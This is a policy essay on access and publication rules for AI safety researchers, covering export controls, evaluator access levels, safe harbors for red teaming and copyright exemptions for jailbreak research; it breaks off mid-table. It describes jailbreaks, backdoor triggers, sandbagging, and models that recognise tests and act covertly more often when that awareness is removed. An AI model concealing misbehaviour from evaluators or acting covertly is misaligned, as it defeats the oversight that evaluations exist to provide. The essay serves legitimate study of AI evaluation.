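# Should AI safety research get special access and publication rules?

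## The question, and how export controls treat research

AI safety research is work meant to find, measure or reduce the harm that AI systems can do. Much of it depends on things developers keep private, such as unreleased models, and some of it produces findings that an attacker could use. Governments and companies have to decide whether safety researchers should get wider access to models, more freedom to publish, both or neither. In a related field of law, U.S. export controls do not restrict most openly published science. Universities call this provision the fundamental research exclusion, and it goes back to a 1985 presidential directive.

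Suppose a group at an American university wants to test a new AI model shortly before a company releases it. The group consists of a professor, two American doctoral students, and two students on visas, one from India and one from China. They want to test the model with its safeguards switched off, to learn how well the model can find and exploit flaws in common software, and then publish their methods and results.

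The group needs both access and permission to publish. *Access* concerns what researchers may use: the model, a version of it without safeguards, perhaps its internals or the company's own test results. *Publication* concerns what they may say afterwards, and to whom. The group can have one without the other. For example, a company can open its model to the group but forbid it to publish, or a government can leave publication unrestricted while a license requirement keeps two of the students from using the model.

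People disagree about how much special treatment AI safety researchers should get, and why. Some want them to have privileged access, lighter limits on publication, or both. Others prefer a single open rule for all research. A third view is that restrictions should depend on how dangerous the work is, whatever its purpose.

### Licenses, deemed exports and release

Several federal agencies control exports. The State Department handles arms, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission deal with nuclear technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls most goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient.

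The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* explains that an item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a license. Other parts of the rules determine whether it needs one, based on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Information that is *not* subject to the EAR carries no obligations under the regulations, whatever the country or recipient. The research exclusion takes information out of the regulations' scope, so a researcher who qualifies does not need to apply for a license.

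If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if nothing crosses a border. This is called a *deemed export*. For the university group, explaining a controlled technique to the Indian student counts as exporting it to India. American citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected persons, such as refugees, are not foreign persons under this rule, so explaining the technique to a Chinese student with a green card would not be a deemed export. Many deemed-export licenses involve people doing research, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*.

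The rules then depend on whether there has been a *release*, which happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either one in speech or writing. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* lists everyday examples, including demonstrations, phone calls, laboratory visits and design reviews. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security's questions and answers for exporters, states that giving foreign persons access to controlled equipment, software or technology does not trigger a license requirement unless the access actually reveals technology. For example, a foreign visitor who glimpses a machine on a factory tour does not necessarily learn how to build it.

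It is harder to say what this means for an AI model that runs on its developer's servers. As the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), architecture or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau held that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Commerce Department departed from that position in June 2026 with an order to the AI developer Anthropic, but lifted the order at the end of the month, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

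The model's answers raise a separate problem. The regulations define technology as, roughly, information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare, noted that this arguably covers some AI outputs, such as those that would help someone build tools for a cyberattack. On that reading, a prompt releases nothing about the model, but the reply may itself be controlled technology, and the user has clearly received it.

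### From black-box to white-box access

"Access to a model" covers a wide range of arrangements. The 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* sorted them by how much of a model's inner workings an auditor can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) added specific methods for these levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

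| Level | What evaluators can do | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning | Misuse of the model's answers |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities the model gives to each next word fragment, or some of its internal activity; train it further on their own data | Working out the model's size and architecture from what it returns |
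| White-box | Read and alter the model's internal activity, follow the signals that training uses to adjust it, and retrain it toward goals of their own | Recovering parts of the model, possibly its weights |

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) adds a level just short of the last one, which it calls *de facto* white-box access. Evaluators can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, the shallowest kind, as typical of current third-party evaluations.

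A model's safeguards are separate from the depth of access to it. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they also run classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen prompts and answers. A company can give evaluators a *helpful-only* version, which was never trained to refuse, or switch off the classifiers, and the evaluators may still see only inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues classify both as black-box methods. The university group therefore wants shallow access to an unusually dangerous version of the model.

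Evaluators ask for that version because when a guarded model refuses to write an exploit, they learn something about the safeguard but very little about whether the model could write one. Someone may later find a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer who reports only results with safeguards in place can make a system look safer than it would be after such a discovery. Retraining the model on relevant data can also bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses, so it gives a better upper bound on what the model can do.

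The same features make the access risky. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack, and even an honest one will end up with notes on which bypasses work. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage this with temporary accounts, audit trails, non-disclosure agreements and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. They base this largely on audits in other industries, which are a reasonable place to start but limited evidence of how AI evaluators behave with such access.

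Time limits matter too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. The outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, which is enough time to try existing tests but seldom enough to build new ones. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access when a model's abilities have jumped or a release decision depends on the result.

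Depth of access matters for export law because it changes what a foreign evaluator learns about the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay treats direct access to weights as probably a release, unlike ordinary prompting. Grey-box and *de facto* white-box access lie somewhere between the two. The weights aren't transferred, but a skilled tester can work out a good deal about how the model is built, and the definition of release wasn't written for that situation.

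### The fundamental research exclusion

The exclusion, in section 734.8 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers technology and software that arise during, or result from, fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. One can read it as a series of tests, all of which a project must pass.

The work must first be research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share broadly. Testing an AI model easily fits this description. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that research at an accredited American university qualifies, though the facts can overturn the presumption, and it accepts that companies and federal laboratories also do fundamental research. The purpose of the work does not matter, so a project to make AI models safer faces the same test as one to make them more capable.

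The exclusion applies even when the findings could be harmful. One of the bureau's examples is a professor who wants to tell a visiting Chinese scientist about unpublished results on engineered ceramics and composites. If the work was fundamental research, the professor probably needs no license. The bureau adds that the professor should assume someone will later debrief the visitor about anything of military value, a risk the government knew about and accepted when it wrote the rule.

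The research must also be intended for publication, though a journal doesn't have to accept it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Once a researcher, university or company decides to keep results private, those results become subject to the EAR.

This has an awkward effect on safety work. Suppose a team finds a reliable way around a model's safeguards and leaves the details out of its paper to avoid helping attackers. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that what investigators redact for security reasons becomes subject to the regulations, while the rest of the project stays outside them. The team may not need a license to share the withheld details with a particular recipient, but it has to check, which it would not have to do if it had published everything.

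Finally, the researchers must not have accepted restrictions on the work for proprietary or national security reasons. According to Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory in California, researchers fail this condition if they give a sponsor or the government approval over publication, or if they accept citizenship-based limits on who may join the team. Results that lose their status this way regain it once every restriction on publishing them has expired or been removed.

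Not every review before publication counts as a restriction. Section 734.8 allows three kinds outright:

- a review solely to protect patent rights, if it causes no more than a temporary delay
- a review by a sponsor solely to make sure that the paper does not accidentally disclose proprietary information the sponsor supplied
- a review of work by scientists at a federal agency or a federally funded research center, under that body's own system for releasing information

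Under notes to the section, researchers can voluntarily submit to government review, or accept specific security controls as a condition of funding, and keep the exclusion as long as they comply and publish only what the review allows. In one of the bureau's examples, the Defense Department has ninety days to review each paper and must approve any foreign nationals on the project. Work that follows those terms is not subject to the EAR.

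Companies get much less latitude. If a corporate sponsor can use its review to decide whether to keep new findings as trade secrets, the research no longer qualifies, at least until the company clears the results. The rules don't clearly cover a developer that wants to review an outside paper for dangerous content, since neither of the reviews open to private sponsors has that purpose. The developer might argue that a safety hold is neither "proprietary" nor a matter of national security. But the section also requires that researchers be free to publish "without restriction," which is hard to reconcile with a veto.

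### The rule for published information

A companion provision, section 734.7, excludes technology or software from the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without limits on sharing it further, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The rule applies wherever the information came from, so a company engineer who has never done fundamental research can use it. It also lets authors send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers before publication, if they intend it to become public on acceptance.

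The research exclusion protects results before publication, such as when students discuss them at a whiteboard. The published-information rule protects both the act of publishing and the results once they are published. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the regulations do not restrict a researcher's ability to publish, although publishing may still break a contract or another law.

The bureau considers a conference open even if it selects participants by expertise and charges a fee that reflects its costs, but not if the organizers forbid all note-taking. By this standard, AI researchers who describe a jailbreak at a confidential workshop have not published it.

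Section 734.7 also has exceptions based on content. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, and so do files posted online that a machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame or receiver. Neither exception depends on who published the material or why. These exceptions show that the government can control a narrow class of published information while keeping the general rule.

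### Results and inputs

The exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs. Under a note to section 734.8, technology or software that is already subject to the EAR stays subject to it when someone gives it to researchers for use in a fundamental research project. The University of Hawaii tells its staff that foreign nationals may be free to see output data, while input data from a sponsor may remain closed to them.

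Physical items are the clearest example of what the exclusion does not cover. In another of the Bureau of Industry and Security's examples, American and British universities study the Marburg virus together, with no limits on publication. They can discuss methods and findings with each other without a license, but they need one to ship virus samples to Britain. According to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, the exclusion also does not cover controlled equipment, research outside the United States, or dealings with prohibited parties or sanctioned countries.

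The same logic applies to information from a sponsor. The bureau has addressed a case very similar to the university group's, in which a company wants to share proprietary information with a university team that includes a Chinese national. If the agreement lets the university publish that information freely, the EAR does not apply to the sharing. If the parties have agreed to keep it secret, the company must determine whether it needs a license and, if so, get one before sending anything. An AI developer will rarely let outsiders publish its weights or the design of its filters, so the second case will usually apply.

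Export controls usually restrict operating an item less than learning how it works. Information ordinarily counts as technology for the "use" of an item only if it covers all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Teaching a foreign student only to run a controlled machine therefore usually doesn't meet the definition, unless the machine's entry on the control list names operation separately. Prompting a model looks more like running a machine than like studying its blueprints. Universities are still cautious, and Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* warns that foreign persons may need a license to use listed items even in fundamental research.

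The exclusion frees research results from a government control but gives nobody a right to inputs. It is quite a direct model for publication rules. A legislature that feared limits on AI findings could borrow the tests nearly as they stand, and would mainly have to decide what to do about findings that researchers withhold for safety. The exclusion is only a loose analogy for access rules. "Special access" might mean that a foreign safety researcher needs no license to use a model, which would resemble an exclusion. It could also mean that a developer has to give the researcher access. That would require a private company to hand over something it owns, and section 734.8 imposes no such duty.

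### The university group's case

The group first asks the company for the model. The exclusion doesn't help here, because the company can refuse. Suppose it agrees, and offers a helpful-only version over the internet with the classifiers off, along with a confidential report on its own tests. It also wants to read the paper before publication.

Under the bureau's older opinions, all four students can send prompts, because a reply reveals nothing about how the model is built. The June 2026 order makes that less certain. The group is not allowed to publish the confidential report, so the exclusion does not cover it, and the company has to classify it and ask about the students' nationalities before sending it. If some of the contents require a license for China, the Chinese student must wait for one or do without the report. The company might find it simpler to insist on an all-American team,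 but according to Berkeley Lab, the group would lose the exclusion for its own results if it accepted that condition.

If the company reviews the draft only to catch confidential material that it supplied, the results still qualify. The students can then work together on all the results, discuss them with colleagues abroad and send the paper to a foreign journal. If the agreement lets the company block findings it dislikes, the results are subject to the EAR until the company clears them.

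Suppose the model, during testing, writes a working attack on a widely used program, and the group decides to leave the code out of its paper. The withheld code becomes subject to the regulations, though the rest of the paper stays outside them. If the code falls under a listed control, the professor may need a license to show it to a collaborator in another country, or to show it again to one of the two foreign students. The decision to withhold is not retroactive, so what the students saw before it raises no new problem. Posting the code on a public website would generally need no license.

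## The case for special access for safety researchers

The university group can't test the model unless the company agrees. People who favor special access for safety researchers think this gives developers too much control over what the public learns about their products. A company that has spent heavily on a model has reasons to interpret ambiguous test results favorably, and it chooses which results to publish. After a 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and about a dozen other civil society groups said that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework."

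Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, added the practical argument that outsiders find faults that insiders miss. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. Outside red teams had found weaknesses in how released models handled languages with little training data. They had also found that paying customers could use the developer's interface to train away a model's safeguards, and that this was hard to detect. Longpre and colleagues doubt that any company's safety staff is large or varied enough to represent users all over the world.

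A list of flaws found by outside researchers doesn't show how many the company's staff had already found. But when staff keep a flaw to themselves, other developers and the public learn nothing from it.

### Terms of service and suspended accounts

The terms of service for commercial AI models usually forbid attempts to get past the safeguards, so a researcher who looks for jailbreaks is breaking a contract with the company. The company can close the researcher's account and may be able to sue.

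Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. Meta's license for its Llama 2 model also ended a user's rights if the user brought the model's outputs into an intellectual property lawsuit.

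"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot check those cases. It does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who showed that Midjourney's image generator had what Southen called a plagiarism problem. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or refund.

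According to Longpre and colleagues, fear of losing an account changes what researchers study. Some choose milder attacks over dangerous ones, or wait for someone else to go first. Others share a finding only with close contacts because they don't know what they may publish. Many work on Llama models, which they can download and test without an account. Closed products get less scrutiny than their millions of users would justify.

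These observations come from informal conversations among the authors and colleagues who already do this work. The authors note that this sample leaves out anyone who was deterred from it altogether and may overrepresent people with a grievance. They also concede that many companies enforced their rules unevenly and that OpenAI was often lax.

### The two safe harbors

The paper proposes that developers make two promises. The first is a *legal safe harbor*, a promise not to sue or threaten researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's published rules. The company would treat their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main U.S. anti-hacking law, and would not claim that they had illegally broken a digital lock. It would also waive any of its terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researchers, the company would make it known that they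 had acted in good faith.

The second is a *technical safe harbor*, which protects researchers' accounts. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers and would not limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests. It would also run an access program with independent and timely review, hear appeals, and restore accounts it had wrongly closed.

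Researchers would have duties in return:

- test only the systems that the company's rules cover
- report vulnerabilities promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would break the law
- avoid disrupting systems, destroying data or harming users
- if they come across other people's data, stop, report it and delete every copy

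The proposal also covers publication, because it sets a confidentiality period. A company gets that time to fix a flaw, but afterward it normally can't keep the paper from being published.

The protection a safe harbor gives researchers depends largely on who decides what "good faith" means. Longpre and colleagues start from the Justice Department's definition for security research, which covers testing designed to avoid harm and used mainly to improve security or safety. They extend it to testing for any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids, such as producing hate speech. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for traditional security research, but both kept "sole discretion" to judge a researcher's good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider removing that discretion the most important condition. Researchers would have to be able to defend their work in court afterwards, which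 a criminal posing as a researcher would be unable to do.

The legal safe harbor is less exclusive than "special access" suggests, because its protection depends on how researchers behave. A hobbyist who follows the rules gets the same protection as a professor.

The technical safe harbor is harder to run. A company that detects a stream of requests for malware can't easily tell whether they come from a researcher or a malicious user. Under the proposal, universities or nonprofits would vouch for researchers in advance and answer for any misuse through the accounts they hand out. The University of Michigan had played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. A company unwilling to delegate the vetting could review suspensions afterwards, with published criteria and an independent check. Either way, someone has to vet applicants, and a company could still choose only a few friendly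 partners.

Neither promise protects researchers from criminal law. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images for any purpose, and a company cannot waive that. The proposal also concerns models already on the market. With both safe harbors, the university group could attack the released model without fear of losing its accounts, but it would have no right to use the unreleased version or one without safeguards.

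### What companies have adopted

OpenAI responded to a draft of the paper by extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research," though the paper's authors thought the scope remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. In June 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) presented the case to policymakers, noting that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers but had done nothing comparable for AI safety research.

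Progress was slow. In July 2023, many leading developers had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by six of the original authors, called the results uneven and found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reward programs for people who report software flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI testing that other companies can adopt. CyberScoop reported that the safe harbor builds on a 2022 Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security researchers and covers work on AI safety and unintended behavior as well as security. Standard wording saves lawyers' time, but it protects researchers only if a developer adopts it.

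Developers can also restrict outside access to their models. In September 2026 the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused external safety testing and that Google was limiting a cybersecurity model to vetted defenders. If the report about Anthropic is right, a developer could still suspend outside testing while its models were becoming more dangerous.

### The request for a copyright exemption

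Supporters also sought legal protection from the government. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the U.S. Copyright Office recommends temporary exemptions to the Librarian of Congress. Good-faith security research already has an exemption. In 2023 a petitioner asked for another to cover research into bias in generative AI, and supporters widened the request to AI "trustworthiness." They argued that a test for racial discrimination might not count as security research.

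Several academics behind the safe harbor paper backed the request, as did HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents included groups that represent copyright owners and the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared that a broad exemption would cover disc players that contain AI, and they argued that contract terms, which the Copyright Office cannot change, were the real obstacle.

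The Office recommended refusal in October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) accepts that the research is important and probably doesn't infringe copyright. The request failed on causation, because the researchers had not shown that section 1201 was what stood in their way. The Office went through the barriers they had named:

- *Account bans.* A banned user who opens a new account with valid credentials has not broken a lock.
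- *Rate limits.* These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher can comply by waiting and trying again.
- *Safeguards.* Filters, hidden instructions and safety training don't lock anything in the legal sense, since an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts gets through. The system processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other.

The evidence of harm did not persuade the Office either. One research team had cut back its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because of account suspensions, but nothing suggested that section 1201 had deterred the team. Southen had opened two more Midjourney accounts and finished the project. The Office also pointed to several published studies in which researchers had attacked commercial models without apparent trouble, and it found no specific example in the safe harbor paper of researchers dropping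 a project because of section 1201. It also worried that an exemption might imply that similar testing outside its terms was illegal.

The Copyright Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said that in denying the exemption, the Office was not judging the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201," according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

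The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, supported granting one. It agreed with most of the Office's legal analysis, but it thought that a researcher who used a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would be circumventing an access control. It also gave more weight than the Office did to academics who said the law had discouraged them. NTIA (2024) complained more generally that software vendors had used access controls to resist research into flaws in their products.

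Supporters took some comfort from the Copyright Office's reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that researchers threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit over common jailbreaking methods can now cite it. They still face legal risk under the anti-hacking law, and under section 1201 if they break encryption for research that isn't about security.

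In the new round of exemption requests, the U.S. Copyright Office grouped the requests into ten classes in October 2026, with the first comments due on December 7 and replies due in March 2027 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The Office plans to recommend renewing the existing exemption for security research until 2030, along with all but one of the other existing exemptions.

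The refusal resembles the limits of the fundamental research exclusion. Both kinds of rule can lift a legal ban, but neither can require a company to restore a researcher's account. Special access therefore requires either voluntary promises from developers or a law that imposes duties on those developers.

### What black-box tests miss

The safe harbors would protect people who test a model from the outside. A second group of arguments concerns how much evaluators should be able to see inside the model.

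A tester with black-box access sees only a model's outputs and has to infer from a sample how it would respond to other prompts. No one can try every prompt, and the results depend heavily on the tester's skill at writing them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* compares this kind of testing to doing biology without a microscope. Some faults appear only in response to a rare trigger. For example, someone may have tampered with a model's training so that a particular phrase sets off harmful behavior, which researchers call a backdoor. A tester who never types the phrase will see nothing wrong. An evaluator with access to the model's gradients, the signals used to adjust it during training, can look for traces of the trigger directly.

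Models can often detect when someone is testing them, a newer problem that researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) makes this problem central to its case. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wrote the piece with AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing.

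Apollo describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then acted covertly. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who can only send prompts can't make these edits, and might have taken the 13.2% rate at face value.

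Reading a model's reasoning can reveal that it suspects it is being tested only if the model writes that suspicion down. Anthropic used probes, small programs that detect particular concepts in a model's internal activity, to check its Mythos Preview model for this awareness. The probes found signs of unwritten awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model put its awareness into words 0.8% of the time. Another tool, which translates internal activity into text, found signs of unwritten awareness 16% of the time. Such tools can misread a model, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that a monitor who reads only the reasoning will miss most cases.

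Developers can also intervene. Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and in Claude Opus 4.6, and certain kinds of misbehavior became somewhat more common. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to run the same test. It also asks for:

- the model's unedited reasoning
- versions with reduced safeguards
- the ability to train the model further
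- access to its internal activity

Its general rule is that outsiders should get access equivalent to what a developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

Apollo has an obvious interest in this argument because its business is evaluating models. The experiments it cites are good evidence that deep access reveals things prompting misses. They are weaker evidence that outsiders would find more than a company's own staff, since developers ran them or helped Apollo run them. The argument for outside access therefore depends on independence. Anthropic, for example, both found the hidden awareness in its own model and decided what to make of it. Parity also has a practical advantage, because a company that has already built a tool for its own tests can't easily claim that providing it is impossible.

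### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues defined three access levels that cover black-box, grey-box and white-box access, information about the model, and time to work. Each higher level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, with written reasoning and versions without safeguards | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious weaknesses; basic assurance only |
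| 2 | Grey-box, with the responses of the safety filters | How the developer ran its own tests, settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days | More reliable estimates of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold |
| 3 | White-box, with full access to the filters | Full internal test reports, details of the training data, safety datasets | More than 20 business days | The best estimate of the model's upper limits; whether hidden behavior exists and the developer's claims hold up |

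The university group is asking for roughly the first level. A clean result would mean only that competent people tried for a month and found nothing obvious. At the second level, the group could retrain the model on examples of software exploits to see whether hidden skill emerged. It could also measure probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers. At the third level, it could investigate whether the model was underperforming on purpose (sandbagging).

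None of the three ingredients can replace the others. An evaluator could prompt a model for a month without finding a backdoor, and one with only five days could make little use of a stack of internal documents. Information matters most when an evaluator wants to check a company's claims. OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could not verify this, so how reassuring it is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI.

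Actual practice falls short of this scheme. Claude Sonnet 4.5's testers had a week, which doesn't meet even the first level's standard for time. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. They think developers could readily provide the second level, since companies have already provided most of its elements separately. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards and details of how these worked.

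### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has come closest to making these requests legal duties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. A voluntary code of practice for these models describes one way to comply.

The Code's standard of "appropriate" covers access, information and time, and signatories can meet it through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three options to their own three levels but acknowledge that the wording leaves room for disagreement. A developer could sign the Code and argue that black-box access is enough. Apollo Research wants official guidance that treats white-box access as the state of the art for deception and loss of control. It points out that the Code already lists internal activity and gradients, where appropriate,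 among what a company's own evaluators should have.

After release, signatories must also let outside evaluators use the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, and read its written reasoning, to watch for new risks. Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators respect certain limits. This promise resembles the two safe harbors, but it covers only the evaluators a company has admitted.

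A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one whose risks it has already assessed. It can also proceed without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

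The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2026. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The university group could therefore benefit from the Code if its model comes from a signatory and the company accepts the group as an evaluator, but it could not demand access in its own right.

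### Do company programs already do the job?

Developers can reply that none of this is necessary, because they already invite outside experts to test models before release, and they run programs that give researchers access, sometimes with free credits. In the 2024 review, four of the seven companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere) had some kind of researcher access program.

Longpre and colleagues thought these programs were too small and too dependent on the company. Few staff handled the applications, and a backlog may explain why some applicants never heard back. Companies often rejected applicants without telling them, let alone explaining why. Researchers had a strong impression that it helped to know someone at OpenAI. Companies also chose their own testers before release, which creates the same conflict of interest as a firm picking its own auditor.

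This evidence is testimony from 2024, with no figures for applicants, acceptances or waiting times, and programs may have improved since then. The evidence on short testing windows is more recent and better documented, and the problem affects even well-connected evaluators. Evaluators can also lose access that depends on goodwill, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with its early access.

The published jailbreak studies that the Copyright Office cited support the companies' side, because they show that outsiders can do a good deal of useful work on commercial models without special status. But those researchers mostly used services open to any customer, and they relied on companies not to enforce their terms. That arrangement can fail when a finding embarrasses a company, and it doesn't help researchers who need to see inside a model or test it before release.

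Some of the complaints are easy to address. A company could publish its selection criteria, answer applications by a deadline and explain its rejections without admitting more people. But no developer will open its models' internals to everyone who asks, so someone has to choose the few evaluators who get this deeper access. Longpre and colleagues would give at least part of that choice to universities, government bodies or civil society groups.

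## The case for one open-research rule for everyone

People who distrust that kind of selection would prefer the government to leave all open research alone, whatever its subject. Nobody would then have to decide which projects count as safety research. The fundamental research exclusion already works this way, because its tests don't depend on the work's purpose.

A safety category would require someone to judge the purpose of research, and officials and companies could use that power to favor researchers they like. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a case about encryption software, the Ninth Circuit wrote that when officials have unlimited discretion over who may speak, people censor themselves even if the officials never abuse it. The court quoted a 1996 National Research Council study in which software vendors said they had good reason to keep quiet about their complaints, because export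 regulators could block their sales. AI evaluators whose access depended on an official status would have a similar reason not to criticize whoever granted that status.

Recent U.S. policy gives this worry some support. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued in June 2026 that the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models while rival models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing. EFF noted that Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic spying. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, so it was unclear which models it covered. Both examples concern companies rather than researchers, and EFF had filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

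### The Corson report

In the early 1980s, some American officials wanted tighter controls on scientific communication because they feared that the Soviet Union was using U.S. research to strengthen its military. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academies study, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), is usually called the Corson report.

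The National Academies panel found that a lot of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union and that some of these losses had damaged national security. But universities and open communication accounted for very little of this. The more serious losses came through legal equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and transfers through other countries. The panel saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a loss critical to national security, though it acknowledged that the Soviets might still have been trying to exploit open communication.

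The panel favored staying ahead through better research, which it called "security by accomplishment," over protecting a lead by hiding results. Secrecy slows a country's own scientists, because fewer people check their work and the best students avoid restricted fields. The panel's main example was the transistor. Americans shared information about it freely in the early 1950s, and the panel credited that openness with the later U.S. lead in electronics. Secrecy also tends to fail over time, since a determined rival can get the same information elsewhere.

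This argument can hold even if open research does some harm, but only if openness helps the country that practices it more than it helps a rival. That is harder to establish for some findings than for others.

The panel made an exception for *know-how*, the practical steps that turn a scientific principle into a working product. It thought people usually learned know-how through long, hands-on work in a laboratory and rarely from papers, so it worried more about foreign visitors who joined research teams than about journals. This distinction fits AI research poorly, because a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is know-how that anyone can copy from a paper in seconds.

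### The four criteria, applied to an AI finding

The panel thought that most university research should be free of restrictions and that the government should classify a small amount. It saw a narrow "gray area" between the two, where limited restrictions might make sense. A technology had to meet all four of the panel's criteria to fall into this area.

Anthropic's Mythos models are a current test case for the criteria. They can find and exploit software flaws, an ability the government cited when it imposed the June 2026 controls. An evaluator who confirmed this ability could publish the finding alone or with the prompts, tools and attack code that produced it.

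| The panel's criterion | The finding alone | The prompts, tools and attack code |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications | Met | Met |
| It has direct military applications, or has civilian and military uses and involves production techniques | Met, since armed forces can use cyberattacks | Met |
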